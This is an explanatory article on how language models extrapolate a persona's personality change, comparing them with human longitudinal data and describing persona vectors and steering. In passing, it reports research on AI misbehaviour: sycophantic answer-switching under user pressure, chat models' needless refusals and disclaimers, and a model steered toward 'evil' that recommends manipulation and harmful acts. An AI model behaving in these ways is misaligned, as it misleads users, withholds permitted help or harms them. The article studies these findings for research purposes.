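# How language models project a persona's development over time

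## What a persona is and what it means for one to develop

In research on language models, a persona is a character that a model plays, with traits, values and a manner of speaking. It can come from a prompt or from training. Most people have used only the Assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude plays when nobody assigns it another. Researchers also ask models to play particular people at a later time, such as when they are ten years older, newly divorced, or in the last chapter of a novel. An extrapolation is what a model says or does when it projects a persona forward in this way. Psychologists have used questionnaires to follow real people for decades, so researchers can compare extrapolations with how people change. They can also look for a consistent idea of change behind a model's extrapolations.

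### From predicting text to playing a character

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a vast collection of writing, until it assigns high probability to the words that follow a given passage. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or a piece of one) and w₁ … wₙ is the text so far. To produce new text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats.

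Predicting text involves keeping track of characters because so much writing is by and about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and does not know that he wants it himself. A model with only this first round of training completed the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. A model that did not track what Linda and David want would have been unlikely to continue the story sensibly.

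A language model can hold a conversation when its input is formatted as a script. Someone writes the opening, with a description of one speaker and perhaps some sample dialogue, and a user supplies the other speaker's lines. The most likely continuation is then roughly what a person of that description would say. Developers then use post-training to adjust the network so that its replies become more helpful and accurate, which produces the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues argue, under the name "persona selection model", that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the network can already play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training ties a model only loosely to that character.

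A system prompt assigns a different persona in the same way. It is text that an operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, recommends setting a role there and adds that even one sentence makes a difference. The prompts in personality experiments are often only a sentence long, though some researchers supply a full biography.

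A model makes up a persona's life when asked about it, rather than storing one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare a persona to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a model picks no object and only has to keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks for the reveal twice, the model may name two different objects that both fit the game so far. The same applies to a persona's future. Suppose a system prompt describes an anxious, untidy nurse of 24. If a user asks to meet her at 54, the model composes an older woman on the spot, and a second request may produce a different one. A single extrapolation is therefore weak evidence, so researchers have to collect many and look for what they share.

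### How answers become a trait score

Researchers need a common scale to compare personas with people, and they usually use the Big Five: extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation), conscientiousness (order and persistence), neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) and openness (curiosity and imagination). *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the scheme to earlier attempts to reduce personality to a few factors using statistics. Raymond Cattell arrived at sixteen factors in the 1940s, Hans Eysenck later arrived at three, and Paul Costa and Robert McCrae then proposed their five-factor model in 1992.

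Researchers mostly measure the Big Five traits with two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 short statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The NEO Five-Factor Inventory (NEO-FFI), Costa and McCrae's own short form, has 60 statements, twelve for each trait, and uses a similar five-point scale.

Two conscientiousness items from the BFI show how the scoring works. UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* gives "perseveres until the task is finished" as a sample item, and item 23 in the version printed in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* is "tends to be lazy". Agreeing with the statement about laziness indicates lower conscientiousness, so the scorer reverses that answer by subtracting it from 6. If the nurse answers 2 for persevering and 4 for lazy, her scored answers are 2 and 6 − 4 = 2, and the average is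 2. If at 54 she answers 4 for persevering and 2 for lazy, the average is 4. The full conscientiousness scale is scored the same way and has nine items, four of them reversed, according to the key on the Olomouc University Social Health Institute's page *Big Five Inventory*. Some researchers report the sum and others the average.

Reversed items also guard against yes-saying. A respondent who answers 4 to both statements is scored 4 and 2, which average to a neutral 3. This matters for models because they often agree with statements that contradict each other, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) lists this among the reasons to distrust their questionnaire scores.

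### Three kinds of time

A persona can change along three different timelines, and only on some of them should it change at all.

Simulated time is time in the character's life. One line of a prompt can move the character forward thirty years without changing the network. The character is supposed to change over that time. If a user asks for a 24-year-old nurse at 54 and the model changes only her appearance, it has arguably failed.

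A nurse persona should be the same at the fiftieth message as at the first, unless the user has narrated the passing of years. But each new message becomes part of the text the model predicts from, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can extend or overwrite the brief description it began with. Persona drift is unintended movement away from an assigned or default persona.

Training changes the network, and with it the persona in every later conversation. Developers intend some of these changes, since post-training exists to shape the Assistant persona, but others are side effects, such as a change of character that comes with training on a narrow skill. Whether a change counts as development or damage therefore depends on what the developer was aiming for.

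The effects of the timelines can also be hard to tell apart. In a long role-play that takes the nurse from 24 to 54, a colder tone near the end might be part of the story or might be drift, and it may be impossible to tell which from the transcript alone. Researchers can separate the two by starting a new conversation for each age, so that only simulated time differs.

### When extrapolations amount to a theory

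An implicit theory of change is the regular pattern in a model's extrapolations that shows how it expects characters to change, whether or not it can state it. "Expects" need mean no more here than that the model gives some futures a higher probability than others. Any model will show some pattern. Six tests bear on whether the pattern deserves the name of a theory:

- Traits move in the right direction. If people on average become less anxious between 24 and 54, so do the personas.
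- They move by the right amount. The usual measure is the standardized change, d, which is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the trait across people. If conscientiousness has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a rise of 0.35 points is d = 0.5.
- The change is specific to the event. A divorce and a promotion should not leave the same mark, or the model has only a general rule that experience improves people.
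- Different people change differently. A model that adds the average change to everybody can match a group's mean and still miss most of what happens to individuals.
- The result survives rewording. "At 54" and "thirty years later" ask for the same woman.
- The change appears in choices as well as in questionnaire answers.

Direction and size, unlike the rest, have to be checked against human data. A model's projections could be coherent and still be wrong about people, for example if they showed everyone turning bitter with age. A character in a novel, though, doesn't have to follow the population average.

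Rewording a questionnaire can change a model's scores even when no simulated time has passed. Wang and colleagues gave questionnaires to people and models repeatedly and with altered wording. The models' scores varied more between sittings than the people's did, and shifted when the wording changed. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, found that small changes to the prompt around the BFI also altered scores, and that models sometimes declined to answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −.07). A study that reports a change in a persona's score after thirty simulated years therefore needs to show that rewording would not have changed the score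 as much.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Personality psychologists distinguish what people say about themselves, what observers say about them, and what they do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) applies this distinction to models. The best-known evidence that the three do not always match in models comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025).

They first tested twelve post-trained models without any special persona, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the control of impulses in pursuit of goals), then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments on risk, bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait score and a task result were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that human studies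 predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all its links, the largest Qwen model matched the predicted direction 82 percent of the time, and it was the only model clearly above chance.

One set of prompts then asked for an agreeable character ("You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and another for a self-regulated one, each in three prompting styles from earlier research. The behavioural task for the agreeable persona tested sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then saw the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and either switched or kept its answer. The task for the self-regulated persona was a card game. The model was told that a bad card would lose it points and end the round, and it chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over.

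Han and colleagues used logistic regressions to predict from the scores whether a persona prompt had been present, rather than estimating how many points the prompt added to a score. In such a model, a coefficient β means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β.

| Persona in the prompt | β for the matching self-report | β for the behavioural task |
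|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The persona was evident in the questionnaire answers but mostly not in the behaviour. One β for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52. The highest β for sycophancy was 0.32, which multiplies them by less than 1.4. That effect was statistically significant, but the results for sycophancy were inconsistent across prompting styles, and none of the results for risk-taking were significant.

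The tasks were narrow, which limits how much these results can show. An agreeable person may still hold firm on a moral question, and the sensible number of cards to turn depends on the odds of the game as much as on self-control. Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. A year later, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), addressed this objection by comparing the Big Five with questions about the specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to turn cards in this game. Across eleven models, with questions and task in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated .40 on average with behaviour in three of the four tasks, about as well as people's intentions predict their acts. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at no more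 than .07.

Much of that agreement depended on the model having its own answers in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a fresh conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07, although for honesty it fell only from .67 to .53. Using thirty character descriptions as personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the cases, but did not restore the link to behaviour in any model that had lost it. So the objection explains part of the original result, mainly the failure of the Big Five, but does not overturn the finding about personas.

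Contreras reached a similar conclusion for models in their default persona, using statements written to cover the habits of chat models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The models' self-reports correlated only .09 on average with 151 people's ratings of their replies. On one factor, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated .53 with other language models' ratings but .18 with people's. A study that checks a model's self-description only against another model's judgement can therefore make the self-description look more accurate than it is.

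A higher conscientiousness score for the nurse at 54 shows how the model describes a woman of that age on a questionnaire. This is still useful, because descriptions can reveal the model's implicit theory of change, and most long-term studies of human personality also rely on questionnaires, so the results are reasonably comparable. But the score does not show that the older nurse would check a dosage more carefully or keep her temper with a rude patient. Evidence of that has to come from tasks she performs or from human ratings of her conversations.

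## How human personality changes, and how people think it changes

Psychologists learn how personality changes mainly from panel studies, in which the same people fill in the same questionnaire every few years. These studies show whether the average score changes, whether people keep their rank within the group, and how much individuals' changes differ from the average change. The results are the standard for judging a model's extrapolations.

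### Three people measured twice

Suppose three nurses fill in a conscientiousness scale at 24 and again at 34, with scores running from 1 to 5.

| | At 24 | At 34 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Carla | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |

Mean-level change is the change in the average score, here a rise of 0.4 points, or d = 0.4 because the standard deviation at 24 is 1.0 point. Rank-order stability is the correlation between the scores at 24 and the scores at 34, here .80. It is below 1 mainly because Ana has overtaken Ben. Individual differences in change are the spread of the last column, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and includes Ben, who became less conscientious while the group average rose.

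If all three had gained 0.4 points, the mean-level change would be the same, but the correlation would be 1 and the individual changes would have no spread. A model that adds the average change to every persona produces this result. If instead Ana and Carla had swapped scores and Ben had kept his, the average would not have changed, and the correlation would be −1.

### How far people keep their places

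*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) provided the then-standard estimates of rank-order stability. Roberts and DelVecchio collected 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies and adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years. Stability rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, then levelled off at about .74 between ages 50 and 70.

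*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis led by the psychologist Wiebke Bleidorn, revised the later part of that curve. It covers studies published from 2005 onward, and its analysis of stability includes 178,503 people. Stability again rose through early life but showed little sign of increasing further after 25. On this evidence, people's rank relative to their peers is about as stable in their late twenties as in their fifties.

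Stability also falls as the gap between measurements grows. *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, a 2021 review by Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, reports correlations of .4 to .6 over ten years. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and 50 years later, and found an average correlation of .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. A teenager's rank among their peers on a trait therefore only weakly predicts their rank at retirement.

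These correlations also show how much individuals' changes vary. If a trait has the same standard deviation on both occasions, the standard deviation of people's changes is that figure multiplied by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the rank-order stability. With r = .5, the middle of the ten-year range, the multiplier is 1, so people's changes over a decade vary as much as their scores on the trait. Some of this variation is measurement error, but it is still far larger than any average change psychologists have measured over ten years of adult life.

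### The average course of a life

On average, young adults become more emotionally stable (lower in neuroticism), more conscientious and more agreeable, a pattern psychologists call the maturity principle. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), an early meta-analysis of 92 samples, found most of the gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability between the ages of 20 and 40, and found a change in agreeableness only in old age. It also divided extraversion into social dominance (confidence and assertiveness), which rose in young adulthood, and social vitality (sociability and energy), which rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Openness also rose in adolescence and fell in old age.

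The 2022 meta-analysis used data from 242,542 people to measure mean-level change and confirmed the trend towards maturity. Its estimates of total change over the lifespan were slightly smaller than earlier ones, except for emotional stability, which showed a larger and steadier increase. But Bleidorn and colleagues describe a temporary dip in conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness during adolescence, and some studies find that the gains of adulthood partly reverse in very old age.

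The most detailed recent figures come from Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people, and estimated a separate average for every year of age. They report two measures of change from age 15 to 90. Net change is the difference between the averages at those two ages. Cumulative change adds up the year-to-year changes regardless of direction, so a trait that rises and then falls back can have a large cumulative change and a net change of zero.

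The third column below converts d to points on a five-point questionnaire, where a trait's standard deviation is usually somewhere near 0.7.

| Trait | Net change, 15 to 90 (d) | Net change in points | Cumulative change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.55 | 1.29 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.15 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.34 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.28 | 1.43 |
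| Openness | −0.54 | −0.38 | 1.58 |

Wright and colleagues corrected these figures for random error in the questionnaires. The correction accounts for about a seventh of the net changes, so scores on an actual questionnaire would change slightly less than the table shows. The cumulative figures need more caution because they sum absolute values, so random error in each year's average adds up instead of cancelling out. Net change is therefore the safer standard for simulated personas.

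A change of half a standard deviation over a lifetime is comparable to changes that nobody disputes. Over the same ages, life satisfaction fell by 0.51 standard deviations and personal income rose by 0.46. By contrast, the nurse in the earlier scoring example, whose conscientiousness rose from 2 to 4 between the ages of 24 and 54, gained almost six times the average rise between 15 and 90. One person might change that much, but a model that projected it for the typical nurse would be far outside the human data.

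### What life events do

The measured effects of life events on personality are small, and few of them replicate, although psychologists have good theoretical reasons to expect life events to change people. For example, a new job rewards punctuality and careful work, and an employee who is punctual and careful every day for years may become more conscientious in general.

*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants, all measured before and after at least one of ten events. For those who went through an event, it calculated the effect size d from the group's standard deviation before the event, with a small-sample correction. Of the 50 combinations of ten events and five traits, eight showed a statistically significant change, where chance alone would produce two or three.

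| Event | Trait | d | Points on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | Conscientiousness | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Marriage | Openness | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Graduation | Emotional stability | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| New relationship | Conscientiousness | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Birth of a child | Extraversion | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Divorce | Conscientiousness | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Unemployment | Emotional stability | +0.10 | +0.07 |
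| Unemployment | Conscientiousness | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Separation, widowhood and retirement had no significant effect on any of the five traits. People were slightly calmer after becoming unemployed, which is the opposite of what common sense suggests. The largest effect, for the first job, comes from only 612 people. Two thirds of the studies also had no comparison group of people who did not go through the event, and people start their first job at an age when conscientiousness is rising anyway. In the studies that had a comparison group, accounting for it lowered the average effect size only from 0.101 to 0.088.

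Even a real effect of this size is little help in predicting how any one person will change. Scores before and after an event correlated .64 on average in these studies, which implies that individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the changes are normally distributed, an average effect of 0.10 means that about 55 percent of people score higher after the event and 45 percent score lower.

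Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) found still smaller effects in a larger analysis, *Life events and personality trait change*, which applied one statistical method to seven panels with 196,256 people. They estimated how far each person's score moved from its usual level in the years around an event, after allowing for normal ageing. The average effect on a Big Five trait was 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.035 points. On the nine-item conscientiousness scale, this is equivalent to one person in three changing a single answer by one point. For comparison, life satisfaction was 0.22 higher in the year after a wedding.

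Haehner and colleagues confirmed some of the earlier findings. Starting a job still predicted higher conscientiousness and emotional stability, and marriage still predicted lower openness, though the difference one year after the wedding was 0.05 instead of 0.18. They did not confirm that a new relationship makes people more conscientious or that having a child makes them less extraverted. They also found that people were slightly more agreeable and conscientious two years before they married, and then fell back. A persona that changes only on the wedding day would not show this pattern.

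Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, call the effects reported so far "unsystematic, tenuous, and difficult to replicate". They compared four reviews, including the two above, and no single effect appeared in all of them. Five appeared in at least three:

- Starting work raises conscientiousness.
- Starting work lowers neuroticism.
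- Divorce raises openness.
- Divorce raises agreeableness.
- A new relationship raises extraversion.

Oeltjen and Kandler suspect that an event's effects depend on who experiences it, when researchers measure the change, and who does the rating. In their own study, 623 people rated themselves three times at two-year intervals, and up to three acquaintances also rated each person. The questionnaire measured honesty-humility and five traits broadly similar to the Big Five. Most effects appeared only in self-ratings or only in acquaintances' ratings. The few that appeared in both included a drop in extraversion after a serious personal failure and a drop in agreeableness after a mental illness. Because the analysis used 126 statistical models with several coefficients each, chance probably accounts for a fair number of the other effects.

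Psychologists also can't yet predict who will change. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reviews 23 studies with 82,374 people and finds no replicable set of variables that explains why the same event affects people differently. Researchers who score a model against a table of expected directions of change for each event therefore have firm human evidence for only a few cells. If a model makes all its divorced personas bitter, the outcome may be plausible, but it doesn't reproduce a known average effect.

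### What people expect

Wright and colleagues also asked a representative sample of 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, from 0 (not at all) to 11 (a lot). Respondents rated the Big Five among the most stable, with averages from 4.58 for extraversion to 5.87 for conscientiousness. They thought health, income, loneliness and self-esteem all changed more.

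Across the 24 characteristics with panel data, respondents' ratings correlated .59 with net change and .55 with cumulative change. But respondents underestimated how much all five traits change relative to the other characteristics. They rated extraversion the most stable of the five, which is correct for cumulative change, but its net change is the largest. A slow decline may be harder to notice than a rise followed by a fall.

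The survey asked about the amount of change but not its direction, and the answers had no unit, so it cannot show whether people overestimate or underestimate the changes. Better evidence on this comes from *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek, 2022), in which 70 students in Poland rated people in general and themselves on each trait, from 0 to 6, in nine periods of life from childhood to over 70.

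The students correctly expected people to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable between adolescence and old age, and less open and less sociable, but they greatly overestimated the size of these changes. They rated people's openness at 4.56 between 10 and 18 and at 1.91 after 70, a fall equivalent to about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, while the panels show a fall of about 0.4. For the other traits, with social vitality standing in for extraversion, the expected changes were between two and a half and seven times the measured ones. The comparison is rough, because a single rating of "people in general" differs from an average over questionnaire items, but the difference in scales alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

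The students were also wrong about the timing of change in some traits. Gutral and colleagues compared the change the students expected from each period to the next with the findings of the 2006 meta-analysis. The expectations matched the findings for emotional stability, openness, vitality and dominance, but not for agreeableness or conscientiousness. The students expected agreeableness to rise gradually, whereas the meta-analysis had found only one significant increase, between ages 50 and 60.

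They also expected their own openness after 70 to be 3.34, well above the 1.91 they gave people in general. A model that speaks as one particular 70-year-old may therefore draw on different beliefs from a model that describes 70-year-olds in general.

People also have beliefs about why personality changes, which psychologists call lay theories. *An Exploration of What People Think Causes Personality Change and Stability* (Rakhshani, 2024) sorted students' explanations into as many as 13 mechanisms. The explanations varied by trait and by whether students were thinking about past or future change. Because a lay theory can vary by trait, a study that asks a language model only one question about why people change may miss much of the theory. Lay theories may also be self-fulfilling. Rakhshani cites an earlier study of 295 college students, in which beliefs about the changeability of traits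 predicted how much the students' own traits changed over four years.

### Facts and beliefs in the same text

A language model learns about ageing from text, little of which reports panel data. Far more of it consists of stories, advice, obituaries and remarks about what old people are like. Stories also tend to be about people who change. Many people come through a divorce much as they were, but a novel about divorce usually has a main character who is changed by it, because that gives the writer more to work with. A model probably learns some mixture of the measured pattern of personality change, popular beliefs about it and the conventions of fiction.

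Measured change and lay belief agree that people grow calmer, more conscientious and less open as they age. A model that reproduces these trends could have learned them from either, so getting the direction right does little to show which. It could also have learned the maturity principle from psychology papers.

The size and timing of the changes are more informative. A projected fall in openness of about 0.4 points between adolescence and old age would be close to the panel data, while a fall of nearly two points would be closer to what the Polish students believed. A steady rise in agreeableness throughout life would also resemble the students' beliefs more than the 2006 findings. Large, uniform effects of life events would suggest that the model is drawing on stories, because the panels show almost no such effects.

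### Limits of the yardstick

The human data come overwhelmingly from Western countries. In the meta-analysis by Bühler and colleagues, 96 percent of the samples were Western and 46 percent were German. All eight panels used by Wright and colleagues come from Western democracies. Even within those countries, the maturity principle may not hold for every group. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults, aged 26 to 65 at the start, for up to 12 years. All five traits declined slightly, including agreeableness and conscientiousness, which the maturity principle predicts will rise. Participants' rank order on the traits was relatively stable, with correlations of .66 to .80. A model that makes every persona more conscientious with age, regardless of background, may be applying a pattern that psychologists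 have established mainly for white Europeans and Americans.

Most of the data are also self-reports, including every sample in the meta-analysis of life events. In the study by Oeltjen and Kandler, underlying traits estimated from self-reports correlated between .53 and .78 with the same traits estimated from acquaintances' reports, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable. Self-reports may also contain some of the lay beliefs that researchers want to separate from actual change. For example, a woman of 60 who thinks that people mellow with age may describe herself as mellow. Panel studies limit this problem because participants describe only what they are like now, not how they have changed.

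It is also hard to separate the effects of age from those of generation. If 70-year-olds in a survey are less open than 20-year-olds, people may become less open as they age, or people born 50 years earlier may always have been less open. Following the same people over time removes much of this confusion, but the effects of historical events can then look like ageing, because everyone in the panel is also getting older. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no statistical method can separate the effects of all three without an assumption. Wright and colleagues assumed that age has continuous effects, and that generations and survey years add separate deviations around them. A slow historical trend could still be mistaken for an effect of age.

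This is harder with simulated personas, because a prompt often gives an age but no date. Most of the text about 70-year-olds in a model's training data describes people born in the first half of the twentieth century or soon after. A nurse who is 24 in 2026 will be 54 in 2056, and no panel study has yet followed her generation to that age.

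## How traits are represented inside a model

To project how a persona will change with age, a model needs some information about the persona's current traits and about which traits fit together in one person. Researchers study this information through the model's answers and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Work on activations has produced persona vectors, which are directions in those numbers that correspond to traits.

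### Which traits people expect to find together

Someone who hears a new colleague is generous will probably assume she is friendly too. Psychologists call such expectations an implicit personality theory. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* (Nunes, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Jerome Bruner and Renato Tagiuri. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues mapped these expectations by asking which trait words belong together. Their map had two main dimensions, a social one running roughly from cold to warm and an intellectual one from incompetent to competent.

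Changing one word in a description of a person can change the whole impression. In an experiment by Nunes and colleagues, students in Lisbon heard a list of words describing a person and then chose other traits that fitted. One list had nine favourable intellectual traits and one social trait. Students chose 42 percent of the favourable social traits they had not heard when that social trait was favourable, but only 2 percent when it was unfavourable. Each version had only about nine listeners, but Solomon Asch had found the same kind of effect in the 1940s by replacing "warm" with "cold" in a list.

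People expect much the same traits to go together in different settings. *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, a review, describes a comparison of how closely people link traits when they think about trait words, look at faces, describe people they know, or describe social groups. The four sets of links correlated at .74 or above. Researchers can compare a model's trait links with people's in the same way.

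### What models' answers reveal

Models are good at guessing which traits go together. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to estimate how strongly the answers correlate in each of 249 pairs of questionnaire statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, were more accurate than the great majority of 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields. However, the academics' median estimates beat both models on most measures.

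In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models one person's 20 answers to a Big Five questionnaire and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as that person, on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. They repeated this for 816 Chinese participants who had completed all ten. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed those in the human data (R² above 0.88), but they were too strong in every model tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the slope was 1.42, so a correlation of .30 among people became roughly .43 in the model's answers.

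Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the random error that weakens correlations in people's answers. The task may also contribute, because the model derived its responses to all nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers, whereas a real person's stress also depends on things those answers don't cover. Whatever the cause, the simulated people were more uniform than real ones. A model that starts with a calm person will portray her as resilient and self-compassionate more consistently than is true of real calm people.

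### How researchers find a persona vector

Researchers have to look inside a network to see how it stores what it has learned about traits, because its answers alone don't show this. Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 28 layers, each of which computes a list of 3,584 numbers for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space and look for meaningful directions in that space.

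Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this approach to Word2vec, an early system that represented each word as a list of numbers. Taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the idea to character traits in 2025 and introduced persona vectors. Their method starts from nothing more than a trait's name and a short description:

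1. A capable language model writes opposed pairs of instructions, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite or absence. The researchers also need questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions. If a user has found a neighbour's lost wallet, an evil persona might advise keeping the cash.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that failed to follow the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, uses a pair of answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one less than 50.
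4. Software records the activations at one layer for every token of each remaining answer and averages them, which gives one list of numbers per answer.
5. The software averages these lists separately for the two sides and subtracts one average from the other.

The last step gives the persona vector:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the averaged activations of an answer that shows the trait, and h⁻ is the same average for an answer that doesn't. Both kinds of answer respond to the same questions, so subtracting largely cancels the effects of topic, and the trait accounts for most of the remaining difference. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one where the vector most strongly affects the model's answers.

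The vector for a trait such as "evil" captures the trait as people described it in the instructions and as the judge model scored it in the answers.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a network had only two activations per token, and a researcher wanted a vector for anxiety. Four answers remain after filtering.

| Answer | Averaged activations |
|---|---|
| Anxious | (4, 7) |
| Anxious | (6, 5) |
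| Calm | (1, 3) |
| Calm | (3, 1) |

The anxious answers average (5, 6) and the calm ones average (2, 2), so v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length, written ‖v‖, is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

To measure anxiety in a new answer, the researcher calculates the projection of its activations h onto v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖ = (3h₁ + 4h₂) / 5

The anxious average has a projection of 7.8 and the calm average 2.8. An answer from the nurse persona with activations (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, two fifths of the way from calm to anxious. An answer at (8, 0) would also have a projection of 4.8. A projection measures only position along one direction, so two very different answers can have the same projection.

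To induce the trait, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing:

h ← h + αv

With α = 0.5, the point (4, 3) moves to (5.5, 5), and its projection rises to 7.3, close to the anxious average. A negative α would make the nurse calmer. Researchers call this kind of addition steering. In a real model, software repeats the addition for every token the model generates, and the network's later layers use the altered numbers.

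The effect gets stronger as α increases. According to Lambert, a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, recommends manipulation at 1.5, and gives extreme and harmful answers at 2.5.

Lambert also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84, while vectors for different traits were close to perpendicular. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait rose almost exactly in proportion to α. Adding two vectors changed both traits.

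Other researchers have applied the method to many more traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53, and Lu and colleagues started from a list of 240 in their work on the Assistant persona.

### Comparing a model's traits with people's impressions

Researchers can use vectors for hundreds of traits to check which traits lie close together inside a network. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) did this for 385 traits in the post-trained Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the result with people's impressions.

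The human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. The quiz had collected 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters from 3.4 million anonymous raters. Geng and colleagues dropped unreliable raters, as well as scales for things like age or hair colour, and averaged the remaining ratings for each character on each trait. They then correlated every pair of traits across the characters. If people tend to rate the same characters as both kind and generous, those two traits have a high correlation.

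Geng and colleagues built a vector for each trait by prompting the model to play characters who had scored very high or very low on it, with prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". The model responded to ten scenarios three times each as five characters from each end of the scale, for a total of 150 answers per end. After a judge model filtered the answers, the researchers subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other. They then correlated every pair of vectors to produce a second table with the same rows and columns as the human one.

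The Mantel statistic measures how well two such tables agree. It is the ordinary correlation between their matching entries, with each pair of traits counted once. Suppose people's ratings give correlations of .8 for kind and generous, .1 for kind and clever, and .2 for generous and clever, and the model's vectors give .7, .2 and .15 for the same pairs. The Mantel statistic is the correlation between these two lists, which is .98.

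The 385 traits form 73,920 pairs, and the Mantel correlation between the model's table and the human one was .77. Each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the entries are not independent and standard significance tests do not apply. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the trait labels on the model's table 10,000 times. The shuffled tables' correlations with the human table averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of .004, and none reached .77.

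Synonyms could explain part of the agreement, since a model can place "kind" near "nice" with little understanding of people. When Geng and colleagues left out pairs within groups of near-synonyms, the correlation fell only to .71. Agreement was highest on scales for traits that show clearly in behaviour, such as empath versus psychopath, and lowest on scales that hardly describe personality, such as activist versus nonpartisan or Coke versus Pepsi.

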